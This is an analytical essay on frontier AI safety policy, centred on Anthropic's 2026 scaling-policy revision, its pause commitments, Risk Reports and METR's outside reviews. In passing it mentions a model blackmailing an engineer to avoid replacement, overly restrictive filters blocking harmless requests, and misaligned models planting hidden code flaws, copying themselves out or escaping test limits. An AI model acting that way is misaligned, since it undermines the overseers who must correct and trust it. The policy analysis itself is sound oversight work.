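The relative standard in European transport regulation, known in French as *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), avoids some of these problems. Suppose the best existing railway has ten deaths per billion journeys. A new one may have ten or fewer, and if it achieves eight, eight can become the standard for the next. Because the standard allows no increase, small increases can't build up. It also prevents a railway company from choosing the most careless operator as its benchmark, which is what an AI developer does when it cites a competitor with weak safeguards.

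Applied to AI, the rule would allow Larkspur 3 to be more capable than existing models only if its safeguards improved enough to cancel out the added danger. Total harm could still grow as more people used AI, just as deaths can rise when a country builds more railways. The rule also depends on existing systems being safe enough to serve as a standard, which nobody has established for frontier models.

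Biological research comes closer to the reasoning that AI developers use. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes treat the added risk from one more laboratory as fairly low, while work on a new pathogen would meet much more resistance. But Williams and colleagues note that those laboratories operate under strict regulatory oversight. A laboratory that wants to start such work therefore isn't the only judge of the risk it would add.

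### Keeping a fixed baseline relevant

The most serious objection to a fixed baseline is that it goes out of date. Suppose Larkspur's model would have added one percentage point of risk in 2023 but now adds only 0.3 points, because companies that sell synthetic DNA have started checking their orders more carefully. If Larkspur must still act as if it were 2023, it will spend money on a danger that has mostly gone. A fixed baseline can also understate risk. If cheap laboratory equipment has made attacks easier, a model that looked harmless in 2023 could now provide the only thing an attacker still lacks.

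A developer can avoid much of this by leaving AI out of the baseline while letting everything else in it change. Meta's current baseline is what people can "currently" do with existing tools but without general-purpose AI. Better DNA checks or cheaper equipment would change that baseline, but a competitor's new model would not. Anthropic's first policy similarly let better defences count towards a lower safety level but excluded other companies' language models.

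Each year it gets harder to observe what people could do without AI. Researchers running an uplift trial can withhold chatbots from the control group, but the participants may have learned their biology from one, and search engines now answer many questions with AI. Estimates of what novices could do without AI will increasingly depend on old data and judgement, which gives a developer room to choose a convenient figure. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 is easier to specify, but it also holds everything else as it was in 2021. A reasonable compromise might be to keep a dated baseline and have someone outside the company revise it on a schedule, with a published list of the changes in defences and equipment that justified each revision.

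None of this resolves the Forum's commercial concern, because a developer with a fixed baseline may still have to wait while a less careful rival sells a similar model. If the developer decides that the commercial loss would be too great, it can use an openly announced exception like OpenAI's without changing the threshold.

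## Anthropic's 2026 policy without a general pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise that its escape clause had qualified. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original policy had stated that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" training if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 contains neither statement. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

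Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays, but only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. It turned the rest of the old commitment into plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has revised the text four times since February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, seems to be the latest.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, those others determine the pace of development, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

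The same passage describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce Anthropic's absolute risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description fits version 1.0, apart from that version's exception for an extreme emergency, but it omits the October 2024 footnote, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had not reduced its own risk. Anthropic's summary of its old policy is therefore closer to the critics' reading than to Karnofsky's.

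### Company plans and industry recommendations

The policy now has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
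| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Having enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
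| Automating AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, and test the models' alignment | Make a strong argument that neither leading states nor the company's own insiders could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

The plan for the first threshold is the firmest. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as today's, with no exception for when a competitor is careless. A footnote in the old policy would have let the company weaken these safeguards, so the new policy is stricter on this point.

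The second threshold shows what Anthropic gave up. Suppose Larkspur 4 can replace one of the specialists, and Larkspur has ASL-3-strength safeguards but needs two more years to reach the recommended security. Anthropic's old policy would have required Larkspur to wait for the next set of safeguards or invoke the exception, but the new one allows it to release the model and describe the shortfall in a public report. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the first and third thresholds but makes no such prediction for the second.

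Competitors' models don't affect whether Claude crosses the second threshold, because Anthropic compares Claude with the best models of 2023. But Anthropic changed the threshold itself in May. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by significantly helping expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Now harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must be able to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which probably makes it harder to cross.

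### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the pause commitment.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
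| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same strong argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

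Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. Neither promise would cover a model that could design a new pathogen but couldn't automate AI research, no matter how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was.

A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective computing power behind AI normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

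In July Anthropic clarified that the second test depends on the actual pace of progress. Suppose AI research would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. The tools have then doubled the pace, but the threshold hasn't been crossed because research is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could be doing a great deal of the research before any promise to delay applies. Anthropic has now revised the definition twice and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on such changes, so readers can at least follow them.

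The policy doesn't define "soon" or how many months make a lead significant. Suppose Larkspur is nine months ahead of Marlow and considers a lead of less than three months insignificant. It can then wait for six months, which is long enough to finish the missing safety work if that takes four months. If the work takes a year, Larkspur goes ahead with half of it undone. Using the lead for safety work is sensible, but the promise can't guarantee that the work gets finished.

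The promise also reverses the burden of proof. Suppose Larkspur doesn't know what Marlow is building. Under the 2024 footnote, Larkspur would have had to keep waiting because it couldn't show that Marlow had passed a threshold or was about to. The new policy lets it go ahead unless it can show that Marlow isn't about to develop a highly capable model. Evidence that a competitor isn't close will be rare if Amodei is right that American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

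Anthropic's second promise applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make the strong argument. The chance that all five can is about 33%, and Anthropic would still need to find this out from the outside. One careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. The promise helps careful companies stay careful, but if Larkspur and Marlow both adopted it while neither had good safeguards, neither would have to improve first.

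The most unusual part of the appendix is the duty to match a competitor's better safeguards. Under OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one, by contrast, a competitor's weak safeguards could justify weaker ones. Suppose Marlow's filters stop 95% of attackers and cost $10 million a year, while Larkspur's stop 85%. Larkspur has to try to match them if it could do so for $10 million, but not if its different system would push the cost to $30 million. Larkspur estimates the cost itself, and it can learn only about safeguards that Marlow discloses. But Larkspur gains little by exaggerating the cost, since the duty doesn't require it to delay a release.

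Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies, and will then have to use its best judgement. The appendix doesn't say who would make that judgement. Elsewhere, the policy puts an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy. That officer and the chief executive make the final decision on development and release, so they would presumably decide this too.

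Anthropic can also pause when the appendix doesn't require it. Anthropic made this explicit in April, after readers found the wording unclear, by stating in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic described its training delay in November as proactive, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

### Stating absolute and marginal risk separately

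Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. For each threat, the report gives the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is fairly small because of other developers' models.

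If Anthropic concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must also explain how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how much the comparison influenced the decision. It must describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is much more than the 2024 footnote required, which was a general acknowledgement and some lobbying.

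Reporting absolute and marginal risk separately makes it harder to hide convenient assumptions. In the earlier example, three small adjustments cut the marginal risk of Larkspur 4 from 0.36 to 0.17 percentage points. They cut its absolute risk only from 1.0 to 0.9 points, because two of them concerned the rival and don't affect absolute risk. A reader who saw both figures would know that the model is dangerous and that the case for releasing it depends on claims about the rival's model.

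But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to express either risk as a number, and it sets no upper limit on either. The report must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. Larkspur could honestly report that its model adds one percentage point of risk, conclude that the medical advances it expects justify that risk, and release the model without breaking the policy.

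The report records the developer's judgement without constraining it, but ending the automatic pause changes the incentive behind that judgement. Under the old rules, Larkspur gained 100 by understating its risk, because an honest answer meant waiting four months. Now an honest answer leads mainly to bad publicity and more paperwork. If avoiding these is worth 5, and outsiders still have a 1% chance of proving a false report, a penalty above 500 is enough to deter Larkspur, whereas the old rules required one above 10,000. The drawback is that a high estimate no longer stops anything by itself. The old incentive remains at the threshold for automating research, where admitting that a model is highly capable can still lead to a delay.

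### Approval by the board and the trust

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The earlier policy only required the board to consult the trust about changes, so the trust's veto is new.

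Requiring approval from the board and the trust is the control most likely to change a decision, because the people who want to release the model can no longer approve the argument alone. But Anthropic requires this approval only when marginal risk plays a major role in the justification, whereas it requires the extra disclosures whenever marginal risk is part of it. The policy doesn't say who decides whether the role is major, so an executive who wanted to avoid the vote could describe the comparison with competitors as a minor consideration. The board and the trust also approve the Risk Report rather than the release, and Anthropic doesn't publish a report with every new model. The policy doesn't make clear whether they would have to vote before Anthropic released a model between reports.

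### Outside review and its triggers

Anthropic must arrange an outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. Redactions are significant if they remove so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge Anthropic's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that redactions are significant.

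Since April, the trust has also been able to request a public or private review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. In version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about them. Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly everything and may publish their disagreements, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

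A reviewer who has seen the evidence makes it more likely that someone will expose a false report, so this control also changes the incentive. But relying on marginal risk doesn't trigger a review. The research on audits discussed earlier suggests checking a company when it claims an exception, which here would mean whenever marginal risk helps justify a decision. A developer with a dangerous model that wasn't highly capable could rely heavily on marginal risk without facing any outside reviewer, unless the trust asked for one. The review may also come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers get the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require it.

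Employees remain an important check, though Anthropic has narrowed their access. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, it promises that report to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. Two hundred people are still enough for someone to notice if a manager changes a figure. Roughly once a year, an outside firm also checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

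### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky pushed for this revision for about a year. He thinks a safety policy should remove as much risk as possible for a given amount of commercial harm. He expects rules that burden a company heavily and achieve little to backfire, though he doesn't value business goals for their own sake. Such rules take up the time of the employees who care most about safety, and people who find a rule unreasonable tend to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose. A binding commitment helps if the people who wrote it predicted the future well, but otherwise it can stop a company from doing the right thing later.

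Karnofsky's evidence comes from watching Anthropic carry out the old policy. The work on filters against biological and chemical misuse went well. Making filters that are hard to trick takes good research, but engineers also have to build them into the product, and somebody has to deal with customers whose harmless questions they block. These people had other priorities, and Karnofsky credits the policy with getting them to cooperate. He believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved such strong protection without it, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

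He thinks the policy had mixed results for security. It led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of its models' weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that less glamorous security work suffered. Employees also disagreed about the purpose of ASL-3 security, and some thought it should stop even Anthropic's own skilled technical staff from stealing the weights.

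Preparing for ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, went worse. Anthropic had never defined it in detail, but people generally understood it to mean protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting releases so severely that the effect would be similar.

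The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Anthropic could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or it could improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't apply soon. Karnofsky thought this also harmed the company's risk assessment, because everyone knew what would follow if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold. He concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

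Anthropic adds in its announcement that it could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. To show how hard the higher ASLs are to meet, it cites RAND's finding that the fifth and highest security level is "currently not possible". This is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic's own recommendations call for roughly the fourth level even for models that automate AI research.

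### The grey zone

One could argue that the shock of a pause by Anthropic might have persuaded governments to act. Karnofsky answers that a developer will probably spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, where it can't show that the risk is low or convincingly show that it is high.

In the earlier example, Larkspur's limit was a yearly risk of 1%, and its evidence was consistent with any risk from 0.5% to 4%. A cautious policy requires Larkspur to stop because it can't prove that the risk is below the limit. But it also can't prove that the risk is above the limit, so it has little evidence to show a government or a competitor. If it paused anyway, Karnofsky expects that most people would think it was raising a false alarm and would be less likely to believe a later warning.

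Anthropic describes the same problem with its biological tests. Its models now pass most of the quick ones, so the company can no longer argue the risk is low. But passing doesn't prove the risk is high, because answering questions isn't the same as succeeding in a laboratory. Laboratory trials could resolve the question, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade others, and it admits that this mostly didn't happen.

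The grey zone is a good reason to doubt that a pause by one company would persuade anyone, but a weaker reason to drop the commitment. Anthropic was in the same position with Claude Opus 4, and it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that they were needed. It could do that because those safeguards were manageable. It expected the next level to be more burdensome, so the argument for dropping the commitment depends mostly on whether a company should accept that burden while its competitors continue development.

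Karnofsky can imagine a situation in which Anthropic pausing alone would be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance. He also denies that the revision means going ahead whatever the risk. He thinks no leading company would ever have slowed down much on its own because of a policy like this, so little is lost by admitting it.

### Promises that can be rewritten

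The critic who remembered hearing that the policy bound Anthropic to the mast objected more generally that a company that can change its commitment at any time hasn't committed itself. In the critic's view, whether Anthropic would pause really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. A defender of the company replied that the old text did state clearly when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the policy could later change was a separate matter. That is a fair defence of the wording, but readers had relied on the promise still being in force when it was needed.

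In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises. He still thinks it broke them, and that this makes future agreements harder, both between companies and between companies and governments. This is a serious problem for a policy that now depends on other developers' behaviour, because a developer deciding whether to pause alongside another will want to know whether the other kept its earlier promises.

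In a second post, Mowshowitz calls the new document a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He expects the most important parts to be the regular Risk Reports, the roadmap of safety goals and the points at which the board or the trust can refuse. He points out that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep the world safe, so anything less is insufficient by its own account. He thinks Anthropic should be trying very hard to meet those recommendations itself, at least while it is ahead. A commenter on the new policy compared Anthropic to someone who promotes veganism while eating meat.

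### Who grades the goals

The roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic promises to report openly on its progress and to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them. But Anthropic both sets the goals and decides whether it has met them.

For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find such weaknesses. The deadline was January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company declared the goal complete in October after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological filters from April to September.

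Anthropic designed this comparison and judged the result. Still, this goal is harder to interpret in the company's favor than a statement that marginal risk is small, because Anthropic had to compare its system with what independent people had found. Goals with an external benchmark like this deserve more trust than those without one.

Williams and Freund worry most about the effect on other developers. They hope that others will copy the roadmap and the Risk Reports, but fear that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. Meta's rewrite two months later did a little of both, though no evidence shows that Meta was following Anthropic. Another critic regretted that there might no longer be any company that promised positive proof of safety before releasing a model, which could make it normal to release models without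 such proof.

Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave these decisions to companies. Anthropic's policy states that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Anthropic hopes to make such rules more likely by publishing what it thinks the industry needs and where its own safeguards fall short. Critics replied that a company that believed this should say it much more loudly.

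Anthropic's chief executive has since been more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise doesn't depend on what competitors do, but it appears in an essay rather than in the policy, and Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

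## How developers' own risk judgements compare with outside checks

No developer seems to have publicly invoked an escape clause so far, or defended releasing a dangerous model by arguing that its marginal risk was low. OpenAI would have to announce an exception, and Anthropic could hardly have used its 2024 footnote without publishing a new version of its policy, so probably neither company has used its clause. But Google DeepMind doesn't have to announce that a rival's model affected a decision, so the lack of an announcement is very little evidence that this hasn't happened.

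Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". Another, simpler explanation may be that a developer needs an escape clause only after it has admitted that its model is dangerous and its safeguards fall short. If Larkspur's limit is a yearly risk of 1% and it estimates the risk at 0.9%, it can release the model without mentioning Marlow.

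Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 seems to be an example of this. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, likes that it covers both absolute and marginal risk. But Anthropic rated the absolute risk from misalignment and from automated research as low, so it had little need for the comparison with competitors. So the useful judgement for outsiders to check is the earlier one, about whether a model is dangerous.

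### Cautious classifications

The clearest case of a developer choosing the more cautious option is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a test of planning tasks related to biological weapons, the model raised participants' success rate 2.5-fold, just below the level for ASL-3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, while keeping the weaker ASL-2 safeguards for its other new model, Claude Sonnet 4.

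Anthropic describes ASL-3 as feasible to implement in the announcement of its 2026 policy, but it had drawbacks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei explains that filters strict enough to catch almost every dangerous biological request also block many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors point out to customers that their own models are more permissive.

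Anthropic had also made the ASL-3 standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025 it changed a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. According to Anthropic's own list of changes, the standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but hadn't published a full definition when it released Opus 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company later pointed out that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, which were still missing. Anthropic therefore made its decision about Opus 4 under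 easier rules than it had first set itself, though this doesn't make the decision less cautious.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to describe the main risks of its models pursuing goals of their own and how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. Two weeks later it replaced the policy that contained the threshold.

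OpenAI made a similar call that month when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution. It launched the model under that classification, so it evidently considered the safeguards required before release ready.

OpenAI's judgement about Astra had greater consequences for its own work. In August it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and in September it concluded that the model had. That level requires safeguards even during development, and OpenAI paused some of its training during this period. But the warning about Astra came only weeks after another model, whose abilities OpenAI had underestimated, broke into Hugging Face, and that earlier misjudgement may partly explain the caution. A Critical rating also doesn't prevent OpenAI from selling a model, since it launched GPT-6 Cyber with that rating in November.

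Anthropic's policy didn't require what was perhaps the company's biggest sacrifice for the sake of caution. According to Amodei's reply, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. None of the four thresholds in its policy concerns cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably used up much of a lead of several months. He was defending his company, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions involved large sacrifices. Mowshowitz adds that other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several of the cases on Amodei's list.

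### How much a cautious call proves

Suppose half of all developers are candid and half are self-serving. When a model is borderline, a candid developer classifies it as dangerous 80% of the time, whatever the consequences for itself. A self-serving developer does so 70% of the time if its safeguards are ready, because the announcement earns trust and delays nothing. If the classification would force it to wait a year, the self-serving developer classifies the model as dangerous only 10% of the time.

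Larkspur now classifies a borderline model as dangerous. If its safeguards were ready, the announcement is very weak evidence that Larkspur is candid, raising the chance from 50% to about 53%. If it faced a year's delay, the announcement is strong evidence and raises the chance to about 89%.

The decisions about Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex look like the first case. Astra and the delayed Mythos models fall in between, because both lost real time. They are evidence against the claim that developers always understate their risk. But nobody has seen a developer classify a model as dangerous when doing so would have stopped the developer for a year or more. Anthropic came closest with ASL-4, which Karnofsky thought might require a pause of years, but it changed its policy before placing any model at that level. We can't tell from the record whether it would have made that judgement honestly.

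Outsiders also see a biased sample of these decisions. When a company applies stricter safeguards, it announces this and newspapers report it. When it decides that a borderline model falls just short of needing them, the decision may get one line in a long system card. If the model is only used internally, outsiders may not learn that it exists. METR's researchers found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of such a model within 30 days, but only once Anthropic itself has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

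### Claude Mythos 5 and the revised threshold

The hardest call to assess is Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic made this judgement even though it wrote in the model's June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic had changed that threshold on 26 May from whether the model can significantly help expert-backed teams to whether it can stand in for a rare specialist. The company's description of Mythos 5 sounds a lot like the old test.

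Anthropic made the change to "better track the threat model of concern", and there is a decent argument for it. Suppose Larkspur 4 halves the time a team spends on routine laboratory work but can't help it design a new pathogen. The team has received significant help and still can't make the weapon. If it fails because it lacks a leading specialist, the new test measures the right thing. Mowshowitz accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For example, a well-funded team might reach the same result by running many more cheap experiments, without anyone of a leading specialist's ability.

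Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the old threshold, because the old wording also required more destructive weapons. Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the classification, because crossing this threshold no longer triggers a delay. The main drawback would have been embarrassment, since the company would have had to discuss publicly whether it had the much stronger security it recommends for such models.

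Still, a developer that revises a threshold a few weeks before a model narrowly falls short of it should expect suspicion, and an outside check would have helped. METR's reviews of Anthropic have covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, but not biology. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August Risk Report but hadn't done so. He would have requested one.

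Mowshowitz no longer takes thresholds like this literally. He expects a leading developer to move or get round a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release and when, given what they knew. But if he is right about how they decide, the written thresholds add little to the judgement of the people in charge.

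### Ratings that Anthropic revised itself

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Its argument supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with that choice, although he finds parts of the argument weak. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could deliberately cause a catastrophe, such as planting hidden flaws in code or copying itself out of the company, and argues that the list is sufficient. Mowshowitz objects that a model can also do great damage as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, because the company did not notice that models had unintended internet access during tests until it did a large review after OpenAI's troubles.

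The change from "very low" to "low" is mildly encouraging evidence that developers admit more risk when a higher rating doesn't automatically stop anything. But neither rating corresponds to a number, so nobody can tell how large the change was.

Anthropic also corrected an earlier judgement about known chemical and biological weapons after finding an eleven-month gap in the coverage of its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The earlier rating had therefore been too favourable, though apparently by accident. An outsider could hardly have found the gap from the earlier report, so the public knows about it only because Anthropic looked for problems and published what it found.

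Anthropic has done this before on a smaller scale. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests that the policy named, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and designed one set of tests without the required safety margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk. For three of them, its remedy included changing the policy. For example, it doubled the time allowed between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That may well have been sensible, but readers have to place a lot of trust in the company when it finds the breach, judges its importance and rewrites the rule itself.

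### What METR found in the Risk Reports

METR has done the most detailed outside checks of these judgements. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. A review like this tests the argument the developer has chosen to make and doesn't estimate the risk separately, so it may miss a danger the developer hasn't thought of.

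The next review, of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, shows that outside review can change a report. METR first reviewed the version of 11 February, then a second version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected the public report to resemble this second version. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the second version mostly presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis.

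METR was much more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support this. The survey had too few respondents and its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which presumably made the model look less capable than the answers showed. And it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

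METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. But some of this evidence arrived after the model's release, and METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had judged only by what Anthropic had presented. Even if Anthropic's conclusion was correct, that is a poor reason to trust the same reasoning when it assesses its next model.

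Anthropic agreed to revise the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

The terms of these reviews have varied a good deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work on the August report as "relatively lightweight", because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed publication entirely, and a veto would have left readers with no way of knowing about the review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments.

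METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But the companies give it access to their models and free usage, and it couldn't do this work if they stopped inviting it. This conflict of interest is milder than a paid auditor's, and METR's criticism of the February report suggests that it is willing to displease a company it depends on for access.

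Other developers have opened themselves to less outside scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI that companies use internally. METR had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier work. But because Anthropic has repeatedly published its arguments, outsiders have found more faults in them than in its competitors' arguments. This difference does not show that Anthropic is worse at judging its risks than the others are.

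### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

The most serious disagreement is about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling would cross the threshold for automated research and could oblige the company to delay. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August report, which covered models up to 15 July, that it didn't believe it had reached this point. It then invited METR to examine the claim and gave it about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

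METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

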